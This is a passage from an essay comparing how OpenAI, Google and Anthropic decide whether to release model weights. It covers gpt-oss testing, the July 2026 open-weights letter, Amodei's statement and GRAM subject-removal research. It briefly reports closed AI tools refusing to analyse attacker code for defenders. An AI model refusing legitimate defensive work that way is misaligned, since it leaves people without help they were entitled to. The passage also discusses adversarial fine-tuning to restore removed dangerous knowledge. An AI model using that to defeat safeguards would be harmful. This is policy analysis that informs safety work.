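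He also raised the ratchet problem, in which other developers could follow OpenAI in releasing a better model on the grounds that the improvement was too small to count. He conceded that this matters less if those developers will publish whatever they like anyway.

Other people who worry about AI risk were more favourable. Mowshowitz quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who praised the company for doing the fine-tuning and for disclosing which outside recommendations it had rejected. David Manheim, who dislikes open releases of frontier models, thought OpenAI had handled this one about as responsibly as possible, but called that "a very low bar". The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt was mostly satisfied with the biology tests and thought the release made the world safer on balance. He still saw about a 25% chance that people would later judge gpt-oss to have reached the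 High threshold.

Greenblatt's estimate is a problem for the conditional reading. A company that released ten models as below the threshold, each with an independent 25% chance of being over it, would have a 94% chance of being wrong about at least one. OpenAI has not said what probability of error it would accept for weights it cannot recall. Greenblatt thinks the benefits justified the risk, but that is a different argument from saying the model was safely below High.

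Along with his praise, Adler complained that OpenAI had once committed to testing all its frontier models this rigorously, failed to do so, and then quietly removed the commitment after he pointed this out. If he is right, OpenAI's careful treatment of gpt-oss is weaker evidence of how it would treat its next open model.

Altman replied to the general worry about misuse by saying that "far more good than bad" would come from the release. He pointed to the model's performance on health questions and its value for privacy, and said people should be able to control and modify their own AI. He also said OpenAI had worked hard on the most serious dangers, especially in biology. This reply defends the release on its benefits as well as on the tests, but does not address the objection about distillation.

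### Critics who suspect a pretext

The opposite suspicion is that companies can cite safety as a respectable reason to keep their valuable models closed. Goldman stressed that OpenAI kept its most valuable intellectual property to itself when it released gpt-oss, and AFP's *OpenAI releases free, downloadable models in competition catch-up* (2025) described OpenAI as under pressure to live up to its non-profit origins by sharing more of its work. Both describe the commercial interests that make people suspicious, though neither claims that the thresholds are a sham. The Reddit poster's guess about the missing Gemma is a more direct version of this suspicion.

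OpenAI's treatment of o3 gives some support to the view that safety is a pretext for keeping models closed, because the company kept o3 closed even though it was below High. But OpenAI has not cited the threshold to explain why o3 or GPT-5 is closed, and a pretext has to be a reason the company gives. When it did cite safety, to delay its open model in July 2025, it released the model a few weeks later, which would be odd if safety were an excuse for staying closed. Clark told impatient users that the bar had to be higher for a model OpenAI could not withdraw, which is true whatever the company's motives were.

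OpenAI could test the suspicion by publishing the weights of o3, which it has long since replaced. It might object that it judged o3 safe only as a hosted model, and that a malicious fine-tune could reach High capability. It could then run the same test on o3 that it ran on gpt-oss and publish the result, even if o3 fails.

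## Anthropic's decision to keep all its weights closed

Anthropic has a safety framework broadly similar to those of OpenAI and Google, but it appears never to have published the weights of a language model. Masnick (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* on 29 July that the company had "so far refused to release any open weight models", and no release is known between then and early December. Anthropic has explained why it considers powerful open models risky, but it does not seem to have explained why it keeps even its oldest and weakest models closed.

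### What happens to old Claude models

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, so that it could offer the models again. It said it has to retire models because the cost and complexity of serving them grow roughly in proportion to their number. It also listed downsides of retirement, including that users lose models they value and that researchers are less able to study past models.

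Publishing the weights would reduce both of these downsides, and other people would pay to run the model. Anthropic does not discuss this option. When it retired Claude Opus 3, a model from March 2024, it kept the model on its own service. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, all paying subscribers can use the model, and developers can request access. Researchers can question Opus 3 this way, but they cannot examine its internal calculations or retrain it.

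On a support page, Anthropic says it hopes to make past models publicly available again someday "in some form". That could include publishing weights, though nothing suggests that Anthropic meant this. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Mowshowitz proposed that others take over the weights if Anthropic ceases to exist, and hold them until they are safe to release. Anthropic has not said when it would consider an old model safe enough to release, or what test it would require first.

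### Kimi K3 and the July letter

Anthropic's position became controversial in July 2026, after Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration considered measures against open models, including sanctions on Chinese labs that it accused of distillation (training on American models' outputs).

OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to agree at first, when Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported that both were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that Chinese advances were "not an argument against openness", but wanted a national framework for evaluating new models and managing their risks.

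On 24 July 2026, 25 companies and groups, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir, published an open letter against restrictions on open weights. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared it in his first post on X, according to Fortune (2026). The letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), argues that open weights widen access to AI, increase competition and give customers more control. The signatories concede that a developer cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. They propose no capability level above which weights should stay private.

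OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not among the first signatories. OpenAI and Google signed over the weekend, which left Anthropic as "the most prominent holdout", in the words of Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed. Anthropic was still not on the list in late November.

The letter did not commit its signatories to publish anything. OpenAI has released no new general-purpose open model since, and The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* reported that OpenAI was said to still be lobbying against open weights after signing. The list of signatories is therefore a poor guide to how the three companies treat their own models.

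### Amodei's statement

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded on 27 July in a statement on the company's website. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

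Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States and use them for military dominance or repression. That danger does not depend on whether the weights are public, and he thinks the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret for an army. His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyber or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems. He thinks open models may be riskier than closed ones in these cases, because it is very difficult to add guardrails to them or monitor their use, and nobody can withdraw the weights once they are released.

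He proposed three measures instead of a ban: keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, deterring "industrial-scale" distillation, and requiring safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. The testing would have to be global, and he thought China might agree to some of it because biological weapons threaten China too.

Amodei wrote that testing, not prior assumption, should determine whether open models pose a greater risk. OpenAI applied a similar principle to gpt-oss, but Amodei wants the tests to be compulsory. In the body of the statement, he does not specify what result should stop a release, or whether testers should first fine-tune an open model to be dangerous. Without that step, using the same test for open and closed models would be too lenient on the open ones.

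Keeping weights closed also protects people only while the weights stay secret. The developer antirez argues that leaks from AI companies are the real risk, because one person with access and bad intentions could leak a model, whereas companies test open models before releasing them. A leak of Anthropic's strongest model would be worse than the release of a weak one. This is a good reason for Anthropic to protect its best weights, but it hardly affects whether Anthropic should publish its old ones.

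### Do open models favour defenders?

The signatories argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models to detect and respond to attacks. Amodei thinks wide access is at least as likely to give attackers the advantage. In biology, for example, he says a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case.

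The signatories have a good example in cybersecurity. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, closed American tools refused to analyse the attacker's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights*. The open model GLM-5.2 did the analysis instead, reviewing more than 17,000 actions. Anthropic's alternative is Project Glasswing, which gives vetted organisations early access to its cyber models. This can also help defenders, but an unvetted organisation under attack may have to wait.

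Each side may be right about a different field, because a software company can often send out a fix within days, whereas a vaccine has to be developed, manufactured and given to millions of people. If so, a developer might reasonably publish a model that is good at cybersecurity but not one that is equally good at virology.

### Removing a subject before release

A developer could do this if it could remove one subject from a model without damaging the rest. Amodei mentioned research on this by Anthropic and AE Studio as a possible way to make open models safer. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes a method called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM).

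GRAM adds several small modules to a language model, one for each sensitive subject. On virology papers, for example, training always updates the virology module but only sometimes updates the rest of the model. On ordinary text, training updates the main part of the model and occasionally switches on a random module, so that the main part learns to work with or without the modules. Afterwards the developer can delete the virology module, which removes most of the model's specialised knowledge of virology.

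To measure how much is left, the researchers compared the model with an ordinary one trained on everything:

compute ratio = training the ordinary model needed to predict the text equally well / all the training it received

If the ordinary model trained for 10,000 steps, and the modified model predicts virology papers as well as the ordinary one did after 6,000, the ratio is 0.6. Much of the skill of predicting any text is general knowledge of language, so this ratio does not mean that the modified model has 60% of the ordinary model's virology knowledge.

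In their most realistic experiment, the researchers trained models with 800 million parameters and gave them modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. GRAM removed subjects about as well as filtering them out of the training data. Producing five versions with different knowledge took five training runs with filtering but only one with GRAM. GRAM also worked better with incomplete labels. When only half of the training data was labelled, the average compute ratio for removed subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering. This matters because no developer can reliably label every dangerous document in trillions of tokens.

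Roland and colleagues suggest that developers could delete the dangerous modules before an open release. A developer that wants only a harmless public model can filter the training data instead, if the labels are good enough. GRAM is more useful to a company like Anthropic, which could sell the complete model to vetted customers and publish a reduced version from the same training run.

The evidence falls far short of what such a release would need. To test whether an attacker could restore a deleted subject, the researchers fine-tuned the model on about half a million tokens, roughly an eightieth of its original training data on each subject. They call this a limited adversary and expect that one with much more data could partly restore even filtered subjects. For gpt-oss, OpenAI assumed an attacker with a seven-figure computing budget. The largest model in the study had 5 billion parameters,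 compared with 117 billion for gpt-oss-120b. The researchers did not test how the later training that turns a model into an assistant affects the separation. They also measured how well the models predict text, which is only indirect evidence of whether the models could help someone carry out an attack.

### Why not publish an old Claude?

If harmless open models are a public good, Anthropic could provide one by releasing the weights of an old or small Claude model. There are several possible reasons not to, but Anthropic has not cited any of them for keeping such a model closed.

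| Possible reason | Who has raised it |
|---|---|
| Nobody can monitor or withdraw the weights | Anthropic, about open models in general |
| Cost | Anthropic, about keeping old models on its service |
| Distillation | Anthropic, about Chinese companies copying its closed models |
| Revenue | Critics of Anthropic |
| Secrecy about training methods | Not raised in this dispute, but plausible |
| Precedent | Not raised in this dispute, but plausible |

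The first reason is strong for a dangerous model but weak for one that would be harmless in anyone's hands. Cost is not a convincing reason either, because Anthropic would have to test the model and prepare the files but would not have to run the model for anyone.

Distillation is a serious commercial problem for Anthropic's newest models. Anthropic accused Alibaba's Qwen lab of using 25,000 fake accounts for 29 million exchanges with Claude, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight* (2026). With the weights, a competitor would need no accounts and could generate as much text as its computers allowed. But few competitors would want to copy Opus 3 now that much better open models are available.

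Secrecy and revenue also matter more for recent models. Releasing a new small Claude might reveal Anthropic's current methods and take customers from its paid service. Opus 3 would reveal methods more than two and a half years old, and Anthropic would probably lose few subscriptions to a free copy.

Concern about setting a precedent seems a better explanation. If Anthropic published the weights of Opus 3, people would ask for the next retired model, and the company would have to explain where it would stop. It can avoid that argument by publishing nothing, and it can still release a withheld model later.

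Concern for model welfare might be another reason for Anthropic to keep its weights closed, and one that other developers are less likely to share. Anthropic says it is uncertain about the moral status of its models, and it preserves their weights partly out of concern for their possible welfare. Someone with a private copy of Claude could treat it however they liked. Anthropic has not given this as a reason for withholding the weights, but it would apply equally to old and new Claude models.

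The benefits of publishing would also be modest, because the models that are safest to release are mostly those that other open models have already overtaken. Opus 3 is a partial exception. Anthropic says many users and researchers find its character unusually interesting, so they would have a use for the weights even though the model is no longer very capable.

### Which Claude models would pass OpenAI's argument

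Anthropic's framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy, and according to Fortune (2025), Amodei noted that Anthropic was the first company to publish such a policy. In the versions that applied in 2024 and 2025, Anthropic assigned each model an AI Safety Level (ASL), which determined the protections the model needed. One trigger for ASL-3 was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This trigger is similar to OpenAI's High threshold in biology.

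Anthropic released Opus 3 at the lower level, ASL-2. In May 2025, it released Claude Sonnet 4 at ASL-2 and the stronger Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 needed those protections, but it could no longer rule this out.

OpenAI's argument for releasing gpt-oss would very probably also justify releasing Opus 3, because Opus 3 was below Anthropic's threshold and far more capable open models are already public. Anthropic would still need to test a version fine-tuned for harmful use, since its ASL-2 decision was about a model that it would host. Sonnet 4 might also qualify, but this is less certain because it is more capable and was released alongside a model that Anthropic could not show was below the threshold.

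Like GPT-5, Opus 4 would fail the absolute part of the argument because its developer, as a precaution, treated it as dangerous. It might still pass a comparison with public models, since even gpt-oss slightly outscored it on Cybench in CAISI's tests.

So OpenAI's reasoning would allow Anthropic to publish the weights of at least one model, and probably several. Anthropic's capability levels do not explain why it has published none.

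### The charge of commercial interest

The investor Bill Gurley offered a simpler explanation, that open weights compete with Anthropic's economic strategy. Another critic, David Sacks, who has advised the Trump administration on AI, wrote that the company would not stop "until they kneecap open source". The Next Web pointed out that Anthropic also has a direct commercial grievance, because the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. Masnick reported that several people he spoke to doubted the accusation, because Fable 5 had been out only briefly and was offline for part of that time.

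Amodei acknowledged that a ban on Chinese open models would protect American companies from competition, but wrote that this "has never been my goal". His opposition to the ban is the best evidence for this, because a company that only wanted to get rid of cheap competitors would have had an obvious reason to support it.

The measures he does support could still help Anthropic, because restricting chips and distillation would slow some of its strongest open-weight competitors. Masnick argued that Anthropic wants to ban everything that makes open models good, and compared distillation to learning from published work. It is also awkward for Anthropic to complain about copying after paying $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books, as Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* noted.

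In August, Amodei replied that some of the rules he favours would hurt Anthropic's business. In a thread archived by The Code, he said he wants to slow the most advanced models without constraining the companies that are catching up, which "helps challengers, including open-weights". He also argued that AI tends to concentrate power whatever the regulations, because models improve with the resources spent on them. He thinks open weights help a little but mostly shift power to whoever has the most computing capacity, as Fortune (2026) also reported. That argument applies better to a huge model like Kimi K3 than to one that runs on a phone, such as Gemma 4 E2B.

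Critics also accused Anthropic of inconsistency. On 12 June, the US government ordered it to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not practically check nationality on a shared cloud service, so it switched both models off worldwide. It objected that the capability that prompted the order was widely available from other models, including GPT-5.5. Supporters of open weights use the same marginal-risk argument.

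The Next Web observed that Anthropic could defend the difference, because it was asking to keep selling a model it controlled, not to give the weights away. During the incident, the models were offline for nearly three weeks, which could not have happened if people had already downloaded the weights. The Next Web also called the position "extremely convenient" for Anthropic, which is true but doesn't make it wrong.

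Amodei does not explain in his July statement or his August reply why Opus 3 is closed. In both, he responds to the accusation that Anthropic wants to restrict other companies' models, but Anthropic could release its own old models without any change in the law.

### Similar frameworks, opposite practices

Commercial interest alone does not explain why Anthropic differs from OpenAI and Google. All three depend on selling access to closed models, as Axios noted, and they all keep their best models private. But OpenAI and Google have decided that giving away some weaker models is worth the risk and the lost sales, and Anthropic has not.

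The safety frameworks of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could not have determined whether each company releases weights, because a threshold at most limits what a developer publishes. OpenAI could stop publishing weights without breaking its Preparedness Framework. Whether a company releases a model it considers safe depends on what it expects to gain and how much it worries about being wrong, and none of the three has published a method for weighing these.
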